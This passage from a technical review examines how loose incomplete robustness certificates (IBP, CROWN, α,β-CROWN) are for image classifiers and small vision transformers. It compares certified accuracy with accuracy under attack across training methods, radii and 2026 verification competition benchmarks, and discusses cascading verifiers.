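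The gains were much smaller on CNN7, which is already wide. Mao and colleagues doubled or quadrupled its width and certified the wider networks by branch and bound, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy typically rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. It fell from 34.17% to 33.98% for the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, although they write that it improved in every setting. The largest gain was for IBP-R at 2/255, from 60.87% to 62.03%.

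Kaulen and colleagues tested whether the wide CNN7 is still the best choice when clean accuracy also matters. They tuned four training methods on five architectures for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and kept the Pareto front, meaning the networks that no other network beats on both clean and certified accuracy. The wide CNN7 did very well, but more than half of the front for SABR came from the standard CNN7, particularly at high certified accuracy. A five-layer network appeared on the fronts for MTL-IBP and for CROWN-IBP, which trains on CROWN bounds with IBP ranges for the hidden neurons. The solver had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks, so wider networks could do better with a longer limit.

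### One network at a growing radius

At radius 0 the box contains only the original image, so every bound is exact and the gap is zero. While the box is small enough that no neuron is unstable, the network is linear inside it, and linear bounds and the LP remain exact. IBP already loses cancellations here, which makes its bounds too wide, but it still certifies an image until the excess width exceeds the image's margin.

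Linear relaxations start to lose precision when neurons become unstable. Suppose that the input to a first-layer ReLU is z₀ at the unperturbed image and can move by rε in either direction. The neuron is stable as long as rε is at most |z₀|. Beyond that, the upper line of the triangle is too high by as much as

((rε)² − z₀²) / (2rε)

which is zero when the neuron first becomes unstable and approaches rε/2 for large radii. For the neuron g in the worked network, this error is 0.09 at radius 0.6 and 0.375 at radius 1. More neurons become unstable as the radius grows, and the error of each one increases. In later layers, loose ranges from earlier layers add to both effects.

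Measurements are consistent with this account. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) finds more unstable neurons at larger radii on CIFAR-10 and on a synthetic data set of concentric spheres, and when training points lie closer to the boundary between classes. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that the share of inputs a verifier can prove robust drops sharply as the radius grows, for several kinds of robust training. At radius 0.3, one architecture had virtually no stable neurons left after training with the competing methods. The paper's own method kept more than half of the neurons stable, but verification of that network still failed.

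The accuracy gap shrinks again once few images are robust, and the radius at which it peaks depends on the verifier. An invented example shows how. Suppose that a network classifies every unaltered image correctly, that its exact robust accuracy halves whenever the radius grows by h, and that a verifier certifies the same fraction of the true distance for every image. The gap is then largest at these radii:

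| Certified fraction of the true distance | Radius of the largest gap | Exact robust accuracy there | Certified accuracy there | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37h | 77.4% | 7.7% | 69.7 |
| 0.5 | h | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.29h | 41.0% | 32.8% | 8.2 |

A looser verifier has a higher peak at a smaller radius. A study that tests a tight and a loose verifier at one radius may therefore measure one near its peak and the other far from it.

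The best evidence from a real network comes from Salman and colleagues' normally trained MNIST network. The gaps of the greedy method and the full LP both grew between radii 0.02 and 0.03, even allowing for every timeout. At 0.05, the solver left too many images unresolved to show whether the gaps had started to shrink.

### A new network for each radius

Most published series of gaps compare networks trained at different radii, each tested at or near its own training radius. A larger box loosens the bound on any given network, but certified training with a larger box also pushes the weights towards a form that the verifier bounds well. The gap can therefore grow or shrink as the radius increases, depending on which effect is stronger.

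It grew in the LP-trained networks of Tjeng and colleagues and shrank in the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Gowal and colleagues.

The growing loss on the LP-trained networks may be due more to the verifier than to LP training, because the certificates came from Fast-Lin-type bounds. On the four LP-trained networks of Salman and colleagues, the greedy method, which gives the same bounds, failed to certify 4.5%, 8.4%, 17.4% and 28.0% of the robust images as the radius grew from 0.1 to 0.4. The full LP missed 3.3%, 1.8%, 0.8% and 2.7%, with no clear trend. The triangle relaxation therefore stayed accurate at every radius, and the growing loss came from the shortcuts that make the greedy method fast.

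The MNIST series of Gowal and colleagues needs similar caution because the network tested at radius 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the one tested at 0.2 was trained at 0.4. The fall in the gap from 0.69 to 0.05 points therefore reflects the doubled training radius as well as the larger test radius.

Kaulen and colleagues provide a more uniform comparison for linear bounds. They retrained CIFAR-10 networks with the published settings of four methods, then measured both certified accuracy with CROWN and accuracy under attack. The difference between the two is an upper limit on CROWN's gap to exact verification.

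| Training | CROWN, 2/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Difference | CROWN, 8/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.73 |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 | 34.47% | 38.77% | 4.30 |
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.30 |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.85 | 33.13% | 35.68% | 2.55 |

The difference is smaller at 8/255 for all four methods, partly because robust accuracy is lower there. As a share of the images that survive the attack, the difference fell from 27% at 2/255 to 15% at 8/255 for MTL-IBP and from 28% to 11% for SABR, but stayed at 7% to 9% for IBP and CROWN-IBP. MTL-IBP and SABR, whose certificates became much tighter, are the two methods that use a weak interval loss at 2/255 and a strong one at 8/255.

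Much of the large difference at 2/255 comes from the looseness of the incomplete verifier, not from a weak attack. On the original MTL-IBP network, an incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of the images and branch and bound certified 63.24%, so at least 11.89% of the images were robust but not certified by the incomplete verifier.

Another comparison by Kaulen and colleagues also suggests that complete verification adds less at larger radii. For each method, they ranked the networks on the Pareto front by CROWN's certified accuracy and again by branch and bound's. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, was between 0.84 and 1.00 at 8/255 but between 0.33 and 0.85 at 2/255. Each correlation is based on only 8 to 13 networks, so the individual values are rough.

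### The size of the box during training

The local version of propagation tightness describes a vanishingly small box, so it doesn't depend on the test radius. It depends strongly on the training radius under IBP training, which raised it to 0.98 on a small CIFAR-10 network, but hardly at all under PGD training.

The two-neuron example from the discussion of certified training shows why. There, the weight w on x₂ made the IBP bound too low by 2wε. Keeping w = 1 lowers the bound by 1.6 at a radius of 0.8, but only by 0.04 at 0.02. At a small radius, the IBP loss therefore does little to push w toward zero, so the network can keep using x₂, which may help to classify the image. PGD training has no such penalty because it doesn't compute interval bounds.

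With SABR, tightness depends mainly on λε, the radius of the small box that training propagates, and much less on ε. SABR at ε = 8/255 with λ = 0.25 should therefore give roughly the same tightness as plain interval training at 2/255, although it trains against a radius four times as large. The pattern also held on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2. For the same λε, a smaller ε gave slightly higher tightness.

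Shrinking the propagated box improved the network up to a point. On CNN7 at 2/255, reducing λ from 1 sharply lowered tightness and raised both clean and certified accuracy, until λ reached 0.4 and tightness fell below 0.5. STAPS, which runs IBP through the early layers and a PGD attack through the rest, showed a similar but weaker pattern. Tightness fell and both accuracies rose as the attack covered more of the ReLU layers.

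The high tightness values at 8/255 depend on the local approximation, which Mao and colleagues also checked with MILP on CIFAR-10, using small networks trained at radius 0.005. The error was below 0.3% for the PGD-trained network, and the approximation overestimated tightness by about 1.2% for the IBP-trained one. They describe the errors as low even at a radius of 0.01, which they say is larger than 8/255. But 8/255 is about 0.031, so the check may not extend to that radius.

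## Judging larger models by cheap certificates

Exact solvers finish on few of the networks that people actually use. For the rest, a developer has a cheap certificate, an attack result and the published gaps of smaller networks, and may be tempted to draw one of these conclusions:

- The cheap verifier certified few images, so the model is fragile.
- The gap was small on small networks with this kind of training, so it is small on the large one.
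- Model X has a higher certified accuracy than model Y, so X is more robust.

All three depend on how loose the verifier is on the networks in question, and a certified accuracy alone doesn't show that.

### From few certificates to a fragile model

Among the images that a network classifies correctly but a verifier can't certify, the share that really are vulnerable is

(clean accuracy − exact robust accuracy) / (clean accuracy − certified accuracy)

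Failed proofs are good evidence of fragility only when nearly all uncertified images are vulnerable, and the vulnerable share can be much lower even for a strong verifier. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on an MNIST network with eight layers of 100 ReLUs at radius 0.026. The network classified 97% of the images correctly, and 86% stayed correct under attack, but α,β-CROWN certified only 28%, with up to 2,000 seconds per image. So 69% of the images were correct but uncertified, and the attack had broken only 11%. A tighter method then cut the share of undecided images to 15% or less on each of the six hard networks in the study. At least 43 of the 69 percentage points were therefore robust images, so treating every failed proof as a sign of vulnerability would have been wrong at least 62% of the time.

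Even when the gap is small, an uncertified image may still be robust. On the IBP-trained MNIST network of Gowal and colleagues at radius 0.1, IBP's gap is below one percentage point. But only 1.86% of the images are correctly classified and not certified by IBP, so between 37% and 44% of those are robust.

The 2026 verification competition shows how much the looseness of one cheap method varies between networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a deliberately minimal entry, SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. On four benchmarks the best tools settled every case, so the exact answers are available:

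| Benchmark | Cases | Provable cases | Proved by SuperSimple | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 150 | 121 | 120 | 99% |
| Distorted handwritten digits | 72 | 64 | 53 | 83% |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 418 | 161 | 39% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 54 | 39% |

SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, so some of its misses may be timeouts. On the sentence benchmark, its attack found all 662 violations, so the attack result was exact and all the error came from the certificate.

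Competition results can also make a fast verifier look worse than it is. SuperSimple proved none of the 127 provable cases on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and none of the 139 on TinyImageNet, but the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had already removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. The counts therefore don't measure how often CROWN fails. They do show that there are 266 cases in which the network was robust but CROWN failed to prove it.

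A low certified accuracy alone is not convincing evidence of fragility. If an attack also breaks most of the images, the attack already shows that the model is fragile, and the certificate adds no further evidence.

### From small networks to large ones

Expecting a large network to have a small gap because small networks did means assuming that they were trained the same way, that the test radii are comparable, that looseness doesn't grow with size, and that the small networks an exact solver could handle are typical.

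Liao and colleagues' results show how much certification depends on training. The table gives the share of images that survived an attack and the share that α,β-CROWN certified under two time limits. Liao and colleagues call the first six networks "verification-agnostic", meaning they were not trained to be easy to verify.

| Network | ε | ReLUs | Survived attack | Certified, 10 s | Certified, 2,000 s | Undecided |
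|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 0.026 | 500 | 90% | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| MNIST 5×200 | 0.015 | 1,000 | 96% | 46% | 50% | 46% |
| MNIST 8×100 | 0.026 | 800 | 86% | 23% | 28% | 58% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 0.015 | 1,600 | 91% | 35% | 37% | 54% |
| MNIST 6×500 | 0.035 | 3,000 | 94% | 41% | 44% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN, adversarial training | 2/255 | 16,634 | 62% | 34% | 42% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 residual network, LP training | 8/255 | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

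The solver decided every image only on the largest network, a residual network, and took two seconds per image. However, that network's clean accuracy is only 29%. On the smallest network, half the images remained undecided after more than 15 minutes on average. Making the time limit 200 times as long added only 2 to 8 points on the first six networks. The number of cases the solver can check grows in proportion to its running time, but the number it has to check grows exponentially with the number of neurons it has to split.

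Networks trained the same way can still differ in how many images a verifier leaves undecided. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen supplied six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which minimizes a weighted average of an adversarial loss and an interval loss. Three are CNN7 networks, and three are a wider version with twice as many filters. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts.

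| Data set and ε | Network | Clean | Certified | Timeouts | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
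| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255 the wide network leaves more than twice as many images open as the standard one, while at 8/255 they leave equally many open. The assumption about size therefore held at only one of the two radii. Width may not be the whole reason, because the networks also differ in clean accuracy and probably in how strongly training weighted the interval loss. Depth could add to the problem, since the LP certified a smaller fraction of the true distance for networks with two hidden layers than for those with one.

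The assumption that the small networks are typical is the hardest to check, and it is probably optimistic. Good bounds let a solver finish quickly by ruling out most cases at once, and they also make an incomplete certificate tight. Kaulen and colleagues found their longest verification times on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which they attribute to complete verification improving most on incomplete methods there. Networks with a known exact gap are therefore likely to have smaller gaps than networks on which the solver did not finish.

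### An ImageNet network without an exact solver

A developer can sometimes bound the gap on the large network directly instead of extrapolating, because the gap can't exceed the difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues did not present their ImageNet results this way, but their figures are enough to calculate the bound.

They trained a wide residual network with 8 million parameters and 1.8 million ReLUs, nearly eight times as many ReLUs as their largest CIFAR-10 model, on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64×64 pixels. There are 1,000 classes, and the radius is 1/255. A complete solver was too slow for this network. Converted from error rates to accuracies on 10,000 validation images, the results are:

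| Training | Clean | Survived PGD | Certified by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51.16% | 0.00% | – |
| Adversarial | 48.48% | 29.97% | – |
| IBP | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

The exact robust accuracy of the IBP-trained network lies between 6.13% and 9.12%, so IBP's certified accuracy is at most 2.99 points below it.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds. Only 9.12% of the images survived the attack, so no sound verifier could have had a gap above 9.12 points on this network. IBP may have missed up to a third of the images that survived. On Gowal and colleagues' IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it missed about 12% of the robust images. The ImageNet result is compatible with IBP being as loose as it was on CIFAR-10, much looser or much tighter. The ImageNet network also misclassifies 84% of unaltered images, although a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right,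 and provably robust, on only 0.1%.

The attack broke every image for the normally trained network, so its robust accuracy is exactly zero and no certificate is needed. The true value matters most for the adversarially trained network, but its robust accuracy is only known to be between 0% and 29.97%, so it could be three times as robust as the IBP-trained network or not robust at all.

### Very large networks and transformers

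The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters for full-size ImageNet pictures. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. These are complete answers about a very large model, but they don't measure how loose incomplete certificates are, because the properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and 18 selected cases don't give a robust accuracy.

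Parameter counts can be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition also includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 cases. Those networks have only five inputs, so a solver can split the input range into small pieces, which is infeasible with 150,528 inputs.

The transformers in the competition are tiny. Two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 have two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than VGG16. The benchmark has 100 images for each at radius 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, removed the images that a strong PGD attack broke and those that a fast CROWN-type verifier could easily certify, leaving only images that neither method settled.

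α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these 200 images robust within 100 seconds each, and Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, proved 111. So on at least 61.5% of the images in dispute, the attack had been right and the cheap certificate too loose.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. If they are correct, the attack gave the right answer every time. But the benchmark contains hardly any vulnerable images, so a tool that reported "robust" for every image would also have scored 100%, and the α,β-CROWN team warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The organisers counted ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples for ACT on other benchmarks, and Marabou's perfect score on vision transformers in 2023 turned out to be unsound. Until another tool confirms the remaining 77 proofs, 123 is the safer reference.

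### Ranking models by their certificates

For two models X and Y and one verifier,

certified X − certified Y = (exact X − exact Y) − (gap X − gap Y)

Even loose certificates rank two models correctly if they are about equally loose on both. The gap between exact and certified robust accuracy can differ between the models, as long as that difference is smaller than the difference in exact robust accuracy.

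This fails for some of the best-known training methods. On the CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen and colleagues retrained for radius 2/255, CROWN certified about 54% and 53% of the images for CROWN-IBP and IBP, but only 50% and 46% for MTL-IBP and SABR. Exact robust accuracy points the other way. Attacks left the CROWN-IBP and IBP networks below 58%, while branch and bound had certified about 63% for the original MTL-IBP and SABR networks. (The retrained versions are different networks, but their clean accuracies are within half a point of the originals.)

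Researchers who tune a training method have to rank hundreds of networks, and complete verification is too slow for that. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method on each data set and radius with 300 training runs, split into three independent searches of 100. They scored every network by its clean accuracy and by a certified accuracy from fast incomplete methods. They tried IBP first, then CROWN with IBP ranges, then full CROWN, moving to the next only if the previous one failed. They kept the networks on the Pareto front of the two accuracies, then verified these, or one from each cluster of near-identical ones, using α,β-CROWN with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

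For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the 300 training runs took about 237 hours, and completely verifying the ten networks on the front took about 1,315. At the same average time per network, verifying all 300 would have taken about 39,000 hours, or four and a half years on one machine.

At 2/255, the search procedure found a SABR network with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, compared with 79.24% and 62.84% in the original publication. For an MTL-IBP network on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 37.56% to 39.80% and certified accuracy from 26.09% to 30.45%. So a certificate that takes little compute can guide a search to networks that are also better by the stricter test.

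Choosing networks by incomplete certified accuracy may not find the best ones. Across all data sets and methods, the rank correlation between incomplete and complete certified accuracy averaged 0.76, but it was 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 0.39 for SABR on TinyImageNet. On a Pareto front, networks with higher clean accuracy always have lower incomplete certified accuracy. A correlation of 0.33 means that this ranking largely disappears under complete verification. Part of the apparent loss in certified accuracy at higher clean accuracy was therefore probably due to CROWN's looseness.

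Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations cover only networks that already scored well under incomplete verification, and they call a full check computationally infeasible. The search also excluded networks with less than 40% certified accuracy at 2/255 by the same measure. SABR's published settings cleared that threshold by only six points, although branch and bound had certified 62.84% for the original network. A network slightly further from interval training could have fallen below 40% under CROWN and never been checked with α,β-CROWN. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about the networks that incomplete verification is most likely to misrank.

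Small differences in rank mean little, because certified accuracy varied by up to about half a point when Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with other random seeds. They also followed the usual practice of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, the fronts were almost always worse, so published results overstate what these methods achieve on new images.

A complete verifier doesn't guarantee a ranking either. Among the competition's six networks, the standard CNN7's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide one's at 2/255, but the ranges for their exact robust accuracy overlap almost entirely. The ranges also overlap at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier couldn't determine which network is more robust in any of the three pairs.

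### Shorter time limits and cheaper proofs

Kaulen and colleagues tested how far they could shorten the solver's time limit without changing the rankings. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 left the Pareto fronts largely unchanged. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the total time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, a factor of six to seven, although they write that it fell by a factor of more than ten. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds per image, which roughly halved the total time.

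The shorter time limit lowers every certified accuracy somewhat, so they still recommend long limits for the accuracies a paper reports. The extra time matters little for choosing between networks on a front, because it raises all their certified accuracies by similar amounts.

They therefore argue that researchers should aim for networks whose proofs take little compute instead of allowing ever longer time limits. Otherwise only groups with large computing clusters can compare methods fairly. Kaulen gives a similar motivation for the competition benchmark, arguing that better certified training is of limited practical use if nobody can establish the guarantees within a reasonable budget.

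The benchmark has 60 images, ten from each of the six networks. For each network, it includes two images that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took up to 100, three that took up to 1,000, and three that had timed out. Under the competition's limits, which averaged six minutes per image, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but no proofs. α,β-CROWN's success rate was 63% because the benchmark uses hard images. It had originally settled 95% of all 60,000.

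The argument for relying on proofs that need little compute is strongest at large radii. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues' tuning gave an IBP network with 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy, and an MTL-IBP network with 54.18% and 35.27%. IBP networks are easy to verify, and here the IBP network's clean accuracy was about three points lower, with no loss of certified accuracy. At 2/255, the best-matched IBP network had 71.40% clean and 55.54% certified accuracy, compared with 81.96% and 64.11% for SABR. A developer who insisted on easily verified networks at that radius would give up more than ten points of clean accuracy and nearly nine of certified accuracy.

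### Cheap methods first, costly ones on the remainder

An image is robust if any sound verifier proves it, so verifiers can be run in sequence. The fastest verifier runs on all images, an attack removes those with counterexamples, and the slower verifiers run only on the images still undecided. This certifies at least as many images as the slowest verifier would alone, provided that every tool in the sequence is sound. A single unsound tool can make the total invalid.

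In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on an MNIST network trained on a semidefinite bound. An LP-based verifier certified 14% of the images and a semidefinite verifier 22%. Running the semidefinite verifier only on the images the LP missed certified 36% in total and cut the time from 156 to 72 minutes. The LP alone was therefore at least 22 points too low. An attack put the upper limit at 48%.

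The 14 and 22 add up to exactly 36, so, taken at face value, no image had both certificates. This is surprising because the semidefinite relaxation is supposed to be tighter. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge. The cascade therefore gained from combining two verifiers that failed on different images, as well as from saving time. Maleki and colleagues also add the constraints of a compute-heavy verifier step by step and stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

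Liao and colleagues use a cascade for harder networks. α,β-CROWN first settles the easy images under a short time limit. For each remaining image, the method bounds the hidden neurons in turn, each with a small MILP that treats only a few ReLUs exactly and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. It chooses those few by solving one LP and using the solution to estimate how much treating each ReLU exactly would tighten the bound. The estimate is never below the true improvement, so a ReLU with a low estimate can stay relaxed without much loss. For the same accuracy, this selection rule needs about one-sixth as many binary variables as an older rule based only on the weights.

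On the six hard networks, one of which has more than 2 million parameters, the share of undecided images fell from 20–58% to 8–15%, at an average of 46 to 417 seconds per image. Treating every ReLU exactly did worse in practice. On the MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, a full MILP with a 10,000-second limit certified 40% of the images, no more than α,β-CROWN did, although 90% had survived the attack.

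If the slow method can't process all the undecided images, running it on a random sample of them still helps. On the wide CNN7 at 2/255, α,β-CROWN left 1,433 of 10,000 images undecided, which makes exact robust accuracy uncertain by 14 points. Suppose a developer draws 100 of these at random and gives a solver several hours for each. If it settles all of them, the estimated share of undecided images that are robust has a standard error of at most 5 points, or 0.7 points of the whole test set. A sample of 100 from the full test set would have a standard error of up to 5 points. Each sampled image that times out again adds about 0.14 points of uncertainty to the estimate.
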